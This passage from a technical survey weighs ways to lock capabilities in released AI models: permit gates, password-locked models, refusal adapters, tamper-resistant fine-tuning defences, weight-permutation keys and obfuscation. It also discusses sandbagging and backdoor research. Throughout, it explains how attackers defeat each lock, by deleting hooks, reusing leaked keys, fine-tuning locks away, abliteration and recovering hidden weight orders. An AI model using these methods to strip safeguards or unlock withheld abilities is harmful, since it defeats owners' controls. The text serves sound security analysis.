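For an approved request, the scramble and its inverse cancel out. (Khan's main formula shows only the inverse, but the correctness proof multiplies the two.) Khan tested this by changing the random number five times for each of six prompts, and the answers stayed exactly the same. The hook therefore doesn't change an approved answer, and deleting it gives the final layer the same hidden state that an approved request would.

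If the user deletes the adapter as well, the original model remains. Khan measured the original models for comparison, which shows how much an attacker would lose:

| Test | Llama, with key | Llama, hook and adapter deleted | Qwen, with key | Qwen, hook and adapter deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, overlap with a reference (higher is better) | 0.257 | 0.059 | 0.265 | 0.065 |
| School mathematics, correct answers | 66.7% | 94.4% | 40% | 35% |
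| Perplexity (lower is better) | 31.1 | 25.9 | 29.8 | 24.5 |
| Tokens per second | 13.7 | 23.3 | 16.0 | 26.5 |

The attacker loses the whole improvement in summaries, which came from the adapter's training. In return, both models predict ordinary text better and run about 70% faster, and Llama solves more of the math problems. These comparisons are rough because Khan used only 20 examples for each task. For Qwen, the math scores differ by only one problem.

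Both original models were already free to download, so only the adapter was worth protecting, and it would be released too. An attacker who wants the better summaries can keep the adapter and delete only the hook. Without a key, the adapter may still answer with the "blocked" marker, but three leaked keys, one for each kind of request, would mostly bypass this because each key is a fixed string that works for nearly all prompts of its kind.

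Khan explicitly assumes that nobody can bypass the hook, that a trusted service handles the keys, and that the server's secret stays secret. All three assumptions fail when users run the whole program themselves. The program needs the secret to compute the scramble, so the download would have to include it.

### What one authorised run reveals

An attacker who can't find the gate by reading the program can buy a permit and watch the program run. Standard debuggers can pause a program after every instruction and copy its memory. These copies would include the gate's decision, the input and output of every layer, and any keys or weights the program decrypted.

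Most language models use all their weights for every token, so even a one-word answer brings the whole model into memory. Some large models, known as mixture-of-experts models, use only a fraction of their weights for each token, so an attacker would need longer or more varied prompts to see all the weights.

Changing the key for every query doesn't necessarily prevent reuse of an old one. SpanKey mixes a new key each time, but its networks learn to accept any mixture of the secret patterns. Yan found that a single random mixture gave 99.2% accuracy on the handwritten digits. Someone who recorded the key from one approved run could therefore reuse it for every other image.

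Hiding the weights isn't enough either if the attacker can still see the values going in and out of each layer. Suppose part of a layer multiplies two inputs by secret weights and adds the results. Inputs of 1 and 2 give 8, while inputs of 3 and 1 give 9. Only the weights 2 and 3 fit both equations. With 4,096 inputs, the attacker needs 4,096 equations, and every token in a run supplies one. A single permit for a long document could supply that many, although rounding would introduce errors and the inputs would have to vary enough.

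The recording won't contain the signing key, because the owner makes permits on another computer. The attacker still can't forge a permit for an untouched copy of the release, but has little reason to try once they have a copy that needs no permits. To make the recording useless, the owner would have to hide the computation, with cryptography or inside a chip.

### Gates on the owner's server

These designs make more sense on a server that the owner controls, where customers can't read the memory or skip a line of code. Ngo and colleagues' black-box guarantees apply there, and Khan's assumptions can hold. Yan intends SpanKey for APIs that limit queries and change their keys regularly.

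Signatures have an advantage over passwords in this setting. If customers sign requests on their own devices, the server needs only their verification keys, and a thief who copies those keys can't impersonate anyone. Ngo and colleagues lose this advantage by having users give their signing keys to the system. Sending only the signatures would be safer.

It is less clear why the gate should be inside the model. A server can check a signature before it starts the model, and look up whether the customer has paid for coding, mathematics or both. These checks wouldn't slow the model by 40%, as K-OTG does, or turn away customers who have the right key. A gate inside the model might hinder a thief who steals the weights without the key, but Yan's experiment with 50 images suggests it wouldn't do so for long.

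A removable check can still be useful when customers who intend to follow the rules run the model on their own machines. For example, a hospital that has agreed to pay for each query could use the check to count queries and to stop staff from accidentally running the model without approval.

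## Can a model be trained to demand a credential?

A developer can train the model to behave differently when the input contains a secret string, instead of adding a separate gate. In the training examples, questions with the string get good answers, and similar questions without it get bad answers or refusals. After training, the same weights detect the string and produce the answer, so a user has no separate piece of code to delete.

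The hidden ability is still in the downloaded weights, because customers who have the credential need it. An attacker can try to recover it with more training, and often only a little is needed.

### From marked pictures to passwords

Ren, Wu and colleagues (2021) applied an early version of the idea to pictures in *Automatically Lock Your Neural Networks When You're Away*, with a small pattern of bright pixels as the credential. They trained a single network, called M-LOCK, on pictures with the pattern and correct labels, and on pictures without the pattern and with wrong labels. They had considered building separate accurate and inaccurate networks, with a third to choose between them, but a thief could keep the accurate one. On CIFAR-10, one version of M-LOCK scored 89.5% with the pattern and 10.2% without it, while an ordinary network scored 89.8%.

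The protection depends on which wrong labels are used in training. In another version, Ren and colleagues moved each unmarked picture's label to the next category in the list. Accuracy on unmarked handwritten digits fell to about 0.1%, far below the 10% that guessing would give. The network had presumably learned to answer one digit too high, so a thief could correct nearly every answer by subtracting one. Random labels avoid this problem, but a network trained with them on German traffic signs still got 49% of unmarked pictures right.

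Three years later, *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) applied the same principle to language models. The researchers hid abilities on purpose to learn whether safety testers could bring out what a model conceals, not to protect the models. A password-locked model shows a capability only when the prompt contains a secret string. Greenblatt and colleagues made theirs by fine-tuning on a strong model's answers to prompts with the password and a much weaker model's answers to prompts without it. Without the password, the locked models therefore wrote bad code rather than refusing to write any.

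Greenblatt and colleagues then fine-tuned the locked models on correct worked answers, called demonstrations, without using the password:

| Task | Problems | Locked model | Weak model it imitated | Demonstrations needed to restore most of the ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 3,837 | DeepSeek Coder 7B | Pythia 1B | Often one |
| Competition mathematics | 12,500 | DeepSeek Math 7B | Pythia 1B | Often one |
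| Explaining mistakes in code | 3,726 | DeepSeek Coder 7B | Pythia 1B | A few, but well short of full performance |
| Multiple-choice questions | 15,439 | Mistral 7B | Pythia 7B | A few hundred |

One example can't teach a model to program, so training on one probably works because the model already knows how and only has to learn which of its two behaviours to use. Multiple-choice questions need more examples, perhaps because a single-letter answer contains little information.

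Fine-tuning on demonstrations from one locked subject often unlocked others, even those with a different password. However, fine-tuning on a subject that had never been locked did little to unlock the locked ones.

The source of the demonstrations matters more than their number. Fine-tuning on demonstrations from a mediocre model made the locked model better than that model, but worse than it was with the password. When the demonstrations came from the same strong model that the locked one had learned to imitate, fine-tuning always restored nearly full performance, even at explaining mistakes in code. This is a problem for an owner who sells permits, because every authorised answer is a demonstration of this second kind. At five cents each, 512 of them would cost about $26.

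An attacker without demonstrations can use reinforcement learning, which needs only a way to tell good answers from bad ones. In one version, Greenblatt and colleagues had the locked model write 640 answers, fine-tuned it on the best 64, and repeated this up to 50 times. This restored most of the ability to write code and explain mistakes. It worked poorly for mathematics, where the locked model imitated Pythia 1B and almost never produced a correct answer to reward. It failed completely when the locked model produced random tokens, so an owner could block this attack by making the locked model do this. However, a few mediocre demonstrations might be enough to get reinforcement learning started.

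Locking a model from the start of training also helps a little. In tests with tiny models of 18 million weights, those locked from the start took two to four times as much data to unlock as those locked after training, but they still needed few examples.

Greenblatt and colleagues did not specifically try to make their locks resist attack, so a determined owner might build a stronger one. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) also reports success in unlocking models through further training, using models built from the much larger Llama 3.3 70B. It warns that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that hide abilities because of goals that emerged in training. Safety testers therefore have reason to be careful with the result, but the warning offers little reassurance to anyone who wants to sell a password-locked model.

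### Keys that customers can share

Later designs used passwords for access control. *SudoLM* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) trained Llama models to refuse medical questions unless the prompt began with a key of ten random tokens. The Llama 3 version, with eight billion weights, correctly chose between answering and refusing 99.8% of the time. Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell only from 65.2% to 63.9%.

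To test whether an attacker could guess the key, Liu and colleagues tried ten wrong keys of each of three lengths, and the models refused every time. This is weak evidence, because Llama 3's vocabulary allows about 10⁵¹ possible ten-token keys. Nearly correct keys are a harder test. *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (2026) reports that its system rejected keys with the last character missing, with a space in front or in wide characters, in all 253 trials of each. In that system, a correct key selects an adapter that reveals information instead of one that protects it. If the owner released both adapters, a user could presumably load the revealing one without a key.

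A long key is hard to guess, but anyone who has it can share it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that SudoLM has one fixed key and that a leak would let others misuse the model. Its owner could train a new version with a new key, but the old key would still unlock every copy already downloaded. The adapter that Khan trained to print a "blocked" marker has the same weakness.

*LOCKET* (He, Duddu and Asokan, 2025) avoids shared credentials because customers can pass them on and attackers can extract them from the weights. Instead, the provider identifies each customer and attaches adapters that make the model refuse requests for features the customer hasn't paid for, such as mathematics or database queries. In ordinary use, the model refused all requests for locked features and lost less than 7% of its performance on unlocked ones. Fewer than 5% of adversarial prompts got past the refusals.

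Locket works only on the provider's server, because a user running it on their own machine could leave the adapters off, and the base model would answer everything. The Locket paper, by He and colleagues, says that fine-tuning can reactivate password-locked features, including those in a 2024 design by Tang and colleagues that uses secret "key prompts". Locket avoids this problem by giving customers only black-box access.

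### Can a model learn to check signatures?

A permit would solve the problem of sharing, since it works for only one input. The owner could try to train a model to give good answers to prompts with valid permits and bad answers to prompts with invalid ones. But the model would have to learn a rule for recognising valid permits it has never seen, whereas a password lock only requires it to recognise one string.

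*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a limit on what this kind of training can achieve. The paper is about backdoors, which are hidden rules that an attacker plants in a model by tampering with its training data. It doesn't discuss access control, so applying its result to permits is an inference.

Let V(x) be 1 if an input x satisfies the hidden rule and 0 if it doesn't. The attacker labels a set of examples S with V and trains a model on them, giving Train(S). A simple test B reads off whether the model's hidden behaviour appears on a given input. Kaneko defines

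h_S(x) = B(Train(S), x)

and points out that h_S is itself a learned copy of V. Suppose the trained model misses 4% of the inputs that should trigger it and reacts to 2% of those that shouldn't. Then h_S makes exactly the same mistakes, so its overall error is at most 4%. This is Lemma 1, and the proof takes only a few lines because installing the rule and learning it are the same process.

If a model learns its rule for accepting credentials from labelled examples, anyone with as many examples can run the same training and get a copy of the rule that is about as good. If no efficient method can learn the rule from examples, this kind of training can't install it efficiently.

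The result depends on several conditions:

- The rule affects training only through the labels. The architecture, starting weights and random choices must not depend on it.
- The training examples come from the same distribution as the inputs on which the model is judged.
- The model applies the rule by itself, without asking an outside server.
- Training and the test B are both efficient.
- The person reconstructing the rule can see the weights and has enough labelled examples.

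Kaneko tested the idea on four models with seven to nine billion weights each: Qwen2.5, Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma 2. Each input was a list of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. Under the easy rule, the model had to react if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under the hard rule, it had to multiply each number by its corresponding secret multiplier, add the results, and react if the remainder after dividing the sum by 1,024 was at least 512.

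A smaller version shows why the second rule is hard to spot. It multiplies three digits by the secret weights 3, 1 and 4, adds the products, and accepts the digits if the sum leaves a remainder of at least 5 when divided by 10. The digits 2, 5, 6 give 6 + 5 + 24 = 35, which leaves 5, so the rule accepts them. Changing the 6 to an 8 gives 43, which leaves 3, so the rule rejects them. A small change to any digit can reverse the result.

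After training on 10,000 examples that satisfied the easy rule, the models applied it to new lists with 86% to 94% accuracy. A second set of models, trained to work out the rule from labelled examples, reached 85% to 93%. With the hard rule, both sets scored between 48% and 51%, about the 50% expected from guessing. The first set still got 82% to 87% of its training examples right, so it had memorised many of them without finding the rule. A model that memorised permits in this way would recognise some from its training data but accept or reject all new ones at random.

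Kaneko acknowledges that lists of 16 numbers are too short to provide real cryptographic security. The experiment shows what ordinary fine-tuning fails to learn, but a specialised algorithm might do better.

### What the result means for permits

The lemma applies most clearly to message authentication codes, in which the same secret key makes and checks the code. Standard schemes are designed so that nobody can learn from examples to recognise valid codes. An owner therefore can't train a model to check them using labelled examples alone.

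Signatures are different because the rule for checking them is public, and it may also be easy to learn. In the toy RSA scheme, the permit for a hash of 4 is 16, and for a hash of 5 it is 14. Someone who knows the exponent is 3 can recover the rest of the verification key from these two permits. It is 33, the largest number that divides both 16³ − 4 = 4,092 and 14³ − 5 = 2,739. Lemma 1 therefore doesn't rule out training a model to check these signatures.

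It is still unlikely to work. Finding 33 took a method designed for RSA, while fine-tuning has to find the rule by making small changes to weights. Fine-tuning failed to learn Kaneko's hard rule, which is much simpler than raising numbers with hundreds of digits to a power.

The owner could write the check directly into the weights, a method Kaneko's result doesn't cover. In work Kaneko cites, Draguns and colleagues built cryptographic operations into a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. But a hand-built circuit is again a distinct part of the model, which a user can try to find and remove.

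Even a perfect signature check wouldn't guarantee that a model stays locked, because an attacker can try to reconstruct the check, forge a permit or remove the lock with further training. Reconstructing a password check reveals the password, which unlocks everything. Kaneko shows that an attacker can sometimes do this from the weights alone. When a rule required up to eight particular strings to appear together, an existing search method called Piccolo produced examples good enough to reconstruct the rule. With ten strings, most attempts failed. By contrast, reconstructing a signature check reveals only the public verification key, which doesn't help an attacker forge a permit.

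Training the lock away doesn't require knowing the rule or having a permit. Kaneko's results don't cover this kind of training, so they don't show how hard it would be. Nobody seems to have tried it on a model with a trained signature check, but the password-locked models suggest that a stronger credential would make little difference, because the demonstrations that unlocked them never contained the password.

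### Making fine-tuning expensive

Since users can fine-tune the lock away, an owner might try to make doing so impractical. Researchers have proposed many such defences, mostly to stop people from removing safety training or teaching a model dangerous skills. Casper and colleagues found that developers often report that their defences withstand thousands of training examples or more, but outside testers usually break the best ones within several hundred training steps.

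Training settings explain part of the difference. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, retrained versions of Llama 3.1 8B that had been treated with earlier methods for removing hazardous biological knowledge. One of these methods, TAR, held up well when the training steps were very small. After 510 steps, the model answered only 31% of the test questions correctly, up from 29%. When the steps were ten times as large, it answered 64% correctly after about 66 steps.

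Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, tested 21 open-weight models, five of which had special defences, against nine kinds of attack. They tried 40 combinations of settings for each pairing of model and attack. The worst attack on each model raised its harmfulness score above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1, while lowering its score on a test of general knowledge by at most 10%. These attacks removed refusals, as an attacker would also have to do to SudoLM.

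Rosati and colleagues tried to slow all fine-tuning with a method called SpecDef. Suppose a model multiplies its input by 2 and then by 3. Replacing these weights with 2,000 and 0.003 leaves the result unchanged, since both pairs multiply the input by 6. But increasing the second weight by 0.001 now raises the product by 2 instead of 0.002. Training has to take much smaller steps to avoid damaging the model, so it takes longer. SpecDef makes a similar change to whole tables of weights. It takes less than 15 seconds to modify ten layers of a model with 20 billion weights.

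This kind of defence also has a fundamental weakness, which Rosati and colleagues themselves prove. An attacker who understands it can restore fast training with effort that grows only in proportion to the model's size. In the small example, the user can multiply 2,000 by 0.003 to get 6, then split that into two weights of ordinary size.

DLR-Lock, from researchers at Apple, relies on a difference between running a model and training it. A computer running a model can discard each layer's values once the next layer has used them. Training needs those values again to work out how to change the weights, so the computer must store or recalculate them. *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues, 2026) replaces one large block in each layer with a chain of 140 to 150 thin ones. The chain has about as many weights as the original block and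 gives nearly the same output, but produces far more intermediate values.

The factor κ measures a lock's strength as the computation needed to adapt the locked model divided by the computation needed to adapt the original to the same standard. In the main test, on a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion weights, the locked model needed 4.8 times as many tokens to reach its best result as the original needed to match it. The locked model also needed a third more computation per token, which gives a κ of at least 4.8 × 4/3 = 6.4. Without optimised software, the locked model took 109 times as much computing time. It never matched the original's best result.

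Honest users pay for this as well:

| | Original | With DLR-Lock |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU), 0.6 billion weights | 40.3% | 36.8% |
| Easy science questions, 0.6 billion weights | 55.9% | 50.7% |
| Yes-or-no reading questions, 0.6 billion weights | 63.8% | 63.8% |
| Time to process prompts of 1,024 tokens, 8 billion weights | 1 | 2.35 |
| Time to process prompts of 32,768 tokens, 8 billion weights | 1 | 1.22 |

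The times are for the strongest setting, with special software already speeding up the locked model. Shorter chains reduce the delay to between 2% and 9% but also weaken the lock. Anyone who wants to fine-tune the model for a harmless purpose has to do the same extra work as an attacker, and loses one of the main advantages of open weights.

Even a factor of 109 may not protect a hidden ability. Casper and colleagues note that an attack with thousands of training steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. If an attack costs $50 on an ordinary model, it would cost $320 at a factor of 6.4 and $5,450 at a factor of 109. Sakamoto and colleagues measured how well the model adapted to new text, but didn't test a password lock, which might take only one demonstration to unlock.

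An attacker could also convert the thin chains back into ordinary blocks. Sakamoto and colleagues estimate that this would take about as much training as applying the lock. They applied it with about 2.9 billion tokens of text, far less than the trillions that developers use to train modern models. One person could do the conversion and share the result with everyone, as with cracked software. The conversion would be harder without text similar to the original training data, which the owner may keep private.

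Some attacks need no training. Hossain and colleagues mention "abliteration", in which a user finds a pattern in the model's activations that accompanies refusals and removes it. This mostly requires running the model, which by design takes little compute under DLR-Lock. Abliteration could work against a lock that makes the model refuse, but probably not against one that makes it imitate a weaker model.

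The most durable protection so far comes from leaving dangerous material out of the training data. According to Casper and colleagues, models that never learned a whole area of science can resist thousands of steps of fine-tuning. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method meant to make this resistance last longer. It finds the parts of a network that would change most if the network learned a forbidden subject, and pushes them into a range where training has little effect.

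Neither approach suits an owner who wants to sell the ability to some customers. A model that never learned virology can't help an authorised virologist, and a part of the network that barely responds to a subject won't respond much better when a password is present. If the download contains everything an authorised customer needs, an attacker has it too. The owner would have to withhold something. Tiered language models attempt this by using a secret key to rearrange the weights.

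## Can a secret key rearrange the weights instead?

An owner can publish all of a model's weights but keep the correct order of some of them secret. Older designs instead encrypt the weights or leave some out of the download.

### Encrypted weights and missing weights

*Deep-Lock* (Alam and colleagues, 2020) encrypted every weight of a small image classifier. A master key generates a separate small key for each weight. The software flips the weight's binary digits wherever the small key has a 1, then replaces the result using a fixed table. For example, a weight of 0110 and a key of 1010 give 1100, which the table might replace with 0111.

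The user supplies the master key with every query. A wrong key produces wrong weights, so there is no yes-or-no check to delete, unlike in software that requires a product key. But once the user enters the right key, the correct weights are on the user's own machine and could be saved. Alam and colleagues suggest keeping the key in a chip that the user can't read.

With wrong keys, their classifiers did no better than guessing, even after an attacker fine-tuned the locked networks on 10% of the training data. This is weak evidence of how hard it is to get a working model, because the attacker could have discarded the encrypted weights and trained a new one from scratch. For handwritten digits, 10% is 6,000 images, and the new network Yan trained for comparison with SpanKey reached 64.8% accuracy with only 50 images.

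AdaLoc, the scheme in *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025), ranks the neurons in each layer by the total size of their weights, sets the weights of the top 5% to zero and keeps the original values as the key. The owner confines later updates to these weights, so customers need a new key but don't have to download the model again.

Earlier locks tended to fail after an update. When Wang and colleagues adapted locked networks from handwritten digits to the CIFAR-10 photographs, three older schemes let people without the key reach 80% to 93% accuracy. With AdaLoc, people without the key got 10%, the same as guessing, while customers with the key got 91.3%.

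An attacker who fine-tuned the AdaLoc network on up to 20% of the training data reached at most 26.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 28.3% on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes. A better attack would probably reach much higher accuracy. Alam and colleagues report that fine-tuning on half as much data gave 78.5% and 82.4% against another lock. The attacker could also start from a public image model, as the owner did.

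AdaLoc's key is large because it consists of weights. For a model with 70 billion weights, a key containing 5% of them would be 3.5 billion numbers, or 7 gigabytes at two bytes each. Wang and colleagues tested only classifiers and warn that the method may work less well on models that generate text.

### Two models in one set of weights

The download for the tiered language models of El Feghali and colleagues includes all the weights, and the key is a list of weight positions to swap. The weights form an ordinary public model until the key's swaps are applied, which produces the keyed configuration that also has the restricted abilities.

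Each swap exchanges two units from different layers, either two neurons or two attention heads (the parts that carry information between tokens). All the weights going in and out of a unit move with it.

Suppose a model has two layers with one neuron each. Each neuron multiplies its input by a weight, adds a number called a bias, and adds the result to its input. (Real neurons also replace negative results with zero or something close to it.) The first neuron has a weight of 1 and a bias of 0, so it doubles its input. The second has a weight of 0 and a bias of 3, so it adds 3. An input of 5 becomes 10 and then 13. If the key swaps the two neurons, the download still contains the same four numbers, but 5 becomes 8 and then 16.

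Swapping two neurons within one layer would achieve nothing, because a layer adds up the contributions of all its neurons and their order doesn't affect the sum.

An owner can't apply such a key to a finished model. When El Feghali and colleagues randomly swapped units containing 5% of the weights of Qwen3 8B, its score on MMLU, the test of general knowledge, fell from 74.7% to 50.8%. They therefore train both configurations from the start, in two stages:

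1. In joint pretraining, both configurations learn to predict ordinary English text. The movable units, about 5% of the weights, change only to reduce the keyed configuration's errors. The other weights change to reduce the errors of both. Because training never adjusts the movable units to suit the public configuration, that configuration comes to rely mainly on the rest.
2. In private fine-tuning, the owner freezes the other 95% and trains the movable units on the private data, in their keyed positions. A penalty discourages changes that would alter the public configuration's predictions on ordinary text.

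Training both configurations at every step would double the compute needed for pretraining. Training the keyed configuration at every twentieth step adds about 5% and works nearly as well. The public model also needs about 6% more steps than an ordinary model to reach the same quality.

The key is small because it contains positions and no weights. Its calculated minimum size is about 6 kilobytes for a model with 180 million weights and about 270 kilobytes for one with 100 billion, though the files the researchers used are larger. An adapter that teaches the smaller model Spanish about as well as the key does takes 3 megabytes, and one of the same relative size for the larger model would take 2 gigabytes.

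### Spanish, instructions and 400 invented people

El Feghali and colleagues hid three kinds of ability, because their models were too small for anything dangerous:

| Private training | Weights in the model | With the key | Without the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion tokens of Spanish | 650 million | Predictions of Spanish text improved steadily | No improvement |
| Following instructions | 650 million | Won over 85% of comparisons | Won about 15% |
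| 400 invented biographies | 180 million | Recalled every fact | Recalled none |

Each biography gives a person's age, profession, hobby and salary. For example, an invented person named Alice is a 42-year-old doctor who swims and earns $83,472. Salaries this specific make lucky guesses unlikely.

Another language model judged the instruction test. The two win rates add up to about 100%, which suggests that the judge compared the two configurations with each other. If so, the keyed model's 85% win rate was against a model with no instruction training, which is a weak baseline.

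Several keys can also share one model. In a version with 180 million weights, one key unlocked German, two unlocked German and Turkish, and three added Spanish. The model's English in the public configuration hardly changed.

### Does fine-tuning bring the private knowledge back?

El Feghali and colleagues then attacked the model that had memorised the biographies by fine-tuning its public configuration on 200 of the 400, without the key. The model soon learned these, but even after 100 passes it could not complete any of the other 200. Models that had never seen any of the biographies gave the same result. Password-locked models are much weaker against this attack, since training on a few examples often unlocks the rest.

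Training on part of the private data did not bring out facts about the other 200 people. It should have if such training could switch the public configuration into the keyed one, so this is good evidence that the key is more than another password.

Facts in invented biographies are unusually easy to protect, because one person's salary gives no clue to another's. An attacker can't work out the missing biographies from the others. Skills are harder to protect because a model can generalize from examples. Someone who fine-tunes the public configuration on a few thousand virology questions may teach it enough that they don't need to find what the owner hid.

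The other experiments suggest how little training this could take. The instruction training used the public Alpaca dataset and took about an hour and a half on eight Nvidia H100 chips. The win rate passed 85% within the first 500 of 4,773 steps, or roughly ten minutes. An attacker could presumably give the public configuration the same training. For Spanish, an ordinary model with 180 million weights did about as well as the keyed configuration after about two and a half hours of training on the same 2 billion tokens.

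No lock can stop people from training a model on Spanish text, so a lock should be judged by whether the download saves them work. A fairer test would hide a skill that took a large private dataset to teach, then fine-tune both the public configuration and an ordinary model on a small sample of that data. If the tiered model improved much faster, the hidden skill would be leaking. In the biography test, the tiered model memorised its half no faster than the others, which is encouraging, but memorising separate facts is a poor guide to learning a skill.

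For now, the method looks best suited to information that an attacker can't get elsewhere, such as a company's records. It is less convincing for dangerous skills that public textbooks and papers could teach.

### Can an attacker work out the key?

An attacker might get hold of part of a key. El Feghali and colleagues tested this case by applying random portions of the correct key, from 5% upwards, with 100 attempts at each size. The model recalled almost nothing until more than 90% of the swaps were in place, and then its accuracy rose steeply.

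The movable units are easier to find because, after private fine-tuning, many of them have smaller weights than their neighbours. The researchers told a simple program how many movable units there were, and it picked that many units with the smallest weights. About 54% of its picks were right (an F1 score of 54.2%), compared with about 5% for random guessing.

One key for the smaller model swaps 878 pairs of neurons. An attacker who knew which 1,756 neurons were involved would still have to pair them correctly, and the number of possible pairings has more than 2,400 digits.

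A large number of possible arrangements doesn't by itself make the right one hard to find, though. A thousand-piece jigsaw has a similar number, and people solve it by checking one piece at a time. The partial-key test counted correct answers, which could stay at zero while the model's predictions slowly improved. A program could try a swap, keep it if the model predicts some suitable text slightly better, and repeat. Ordinary English text might be enough, since the model is good at English with the full key. El Feghali and colleagues list systematic searches for the arrangement among the attacks they haven't tried.

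Researchers have already recovered hidden arrangements in a related setting. In *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) studied systems that disguise a model's weights before a protected part of the processor sends them to an ordinary graphics chip. The disguises include reordering and rescaling columns of weights. If the owner made the model by fine-tuning a public one, its columns still resemble the public columns, and an attacker can match them. For example, a disguised column of 4.2, 9.8 and 2 is probably twice a public column of 2, 5 and 1, with small changes from fine-tuning. Zhou and colleagues used such matches and a little fine-tuning to build close copies of the hidden models.

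*Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) describes an attack on one of these systems that needs no queries and no training data. The attacker uses the public starting model to work out the hidden order. An image model rebuilt this way matched the original on 98.35% of its outputs.

A tiered model trained from scratch has no public original to compare it with, but its owner could create one by accident. Private fine-tuning changes only the movable units. If the owner published the model both before and after fine-tuning, anyone could compare the two files and see exactly which units had changed, although the correct pairing would still be secret.

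El Feghali and colleagues acknowledge that they have no proof of security and that larger models may leak in new ways. Their larger model has less than a hundredth as many weights as a 70-billion-weight model. They suggest training the movable units to have weights of normal size, which should make those units harder to spot.

### A key for the weights or a permit for each input?

This table compares weight keys with permits. It assumes that nobody can remove the gate, which is a large assumption:

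| | Weight key | Permit |
|---|---|---|
| What it unlocks | An ability, for every prompt | One answer |
| Contact with the owner | Once | For every query |
| What the owner can refuse | A customer | A customer or a single query |
| What the owner can charge for | Access | Each use |
| If it leaks | Anyone can use the ability | Anyone can get that answer |

A key has advantages for honest customers. A hospital could fetch it once, disconnect its computers from the internet and never show the model's owner a prompt. The public can still run and study the ordinary configuration without permission.

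However, one dishonest customer can permanently undo the protection. A 270-kilobyte key is small enough to email, and customers with the same clearance share the same key, so a leaked copy doesn't show who leaked it. A customer could also share the rearranged weights, which are an ordinary model that anyone can run without a key. In the games that Cheng and colleagues define, obtaining one key already counts as extraction.

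As with SudoLM's password, the owner can't stop a leaked key from working on copies already downloaded. The owner can choose a new key for future releases, but this means pretraining another model because both configurations have to be present from the start of training. AdaLoc makes new keys easier to create, but Wang and colleagues leave revocation to future work.

Giving customers different keys limits the damage from a leak. *SECNEURON* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2025) sorts a model's neurons by the tasks they matter for and encrypts each group separately. Every customer downloads the same file but can decrypt only the neurons for approved tasks. With health questions locked, a model with 6.7 billion weights correctly predicted 25.7% of the tokens in health texts, down from 47.2%. Its accuracy on email, code, mathematics and stories fell by less than half a percentage point. To change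 a customer's permissions, the owner sends 694 bytes instead of another 6.4-gigabyte file.

Customers with permission for mathematics and stories can't combine their keys to unlock code. But customers who together have permission for every task can pool their keys and recover the whole model. SecNeuron treats this as a problem for the owner's access policy. It also doesn't test whether fine-tuning could restore a locked task, which matters because the unlocked neurons still form a working language model.

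A weight key might therefore suit a dozen laboratories that the owner knows well and can hold to a contract, but with ten thousand customers there will eventually be a leak.

### A key that protects editing

*Secret Coordinates*, an MIT student report by Choi, uses a key for a more modest purpose. Everyone can use all of the model's abilities, but only people with the key can make certain changes to it efficiently. An owner might want this to make safety training harder to remove while still letting approved partners adapt the model.

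Like SpecDef, the method works because different weights can compute the same thing. Suppose one layer passes the numbers 3 and 1 to the next. The owner treats them as the coordinates of a point, secretly rotates the point 45 degrees around the origin, and adjusts the next layer to rotate it back. The first layer now passes on about 1.41 and 2.83, but the model's answers stay the same.

Suppose someone wants to double the first original number and set the second to zero. A person who knows the rotation can undo it, make the change and rotate again. In the published version, the same edit means replacing both numbers with their sum, about 4.24. Some of the editing methods that need the least compute rescale each number separately, and that can't produce this edit for every input.

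Choi proves that this effect grows with the size of the layer. If a layer passes on d numbers and the rotation is random, rescaling those numbers separately captures on average only 2/(d + 2) of an edit whose changes add up to zero. For 4,096 numbers, that is about 0.05%. The proof covers a two-layer model without the nonlinear functions that real networks use between layers.

Most people who adapt models do more than rescale. LoRA, the most common kind of adapter, can mix all the numbers in a layer. The number of values a LoRA edit needs depends on its rank, roughly the number of independent patterns needed to build it, and a rotation doesn't change the rank. To rescale 10 of 4,096 hidden numbers, an editor with the key sets 10 values, while one without it needs about 82,000. But 82,000 is very few for fine-tuning. The adapter that taught Spanish to El Feghali and colleagues' smaller model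 had about 1.8 million. In Choi's simulations, such dense updates succeeded as soon as their rank matched that of the hidden edit, and ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights also bypasses the key.

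## Can obfuscation or encryption make the check impossible to remove?

Users can remove a check because they can see which parts of the program do the useful work. An owner might therefore try to make the whole program unreadable.

Software companies have long disguised their code to make checks like this harder to remove. Cheng and colleagues suggest shuffling the blocks of a network, adding code that does nothing and mixing the result of the permit check into calculations throughout the model. For example, many networks have a step that replaces every negative number with 0. Without a valid permit, the altered step would replace every number below 1 with 1, which ruins the answer. These disguises barely slow the model down, but a user who finds the result of the check can still set it to "valid" by hand. Cheng and colleagues expect a dedicated team to break any such disguise eventually.

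### A disguise for the weights

TaylorMLP, a 2024 scheme, disguises the weights themselves. Anyone can run the released model, but it runs up to eight times slower than the original, so the owner can keep the fast version for approved customers. Its designers also claimed that users couldn't fine-tune the released version.

The scheme replaces a neuron's weights with numbers that describe how the neuron behaves near a typical input. Suppose a neuron adds a bias of 1 to its input z, cubes the result and multiplies it by a weight of 2. (Real neurons use other curves.) If a typical input is 2, the neuron's output near that point is roughly

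54 + 54(z − 2) + 18(z − 2)²

This kind of formula is called a Taylor series. For an input of 2.1 it gives 59.58, while the neuron gives 59.582. The owner publishes the typical input and the numbers 54, 54 and 18, but not the weight or the bias. Computing several terms instead of one makes the released model slower.

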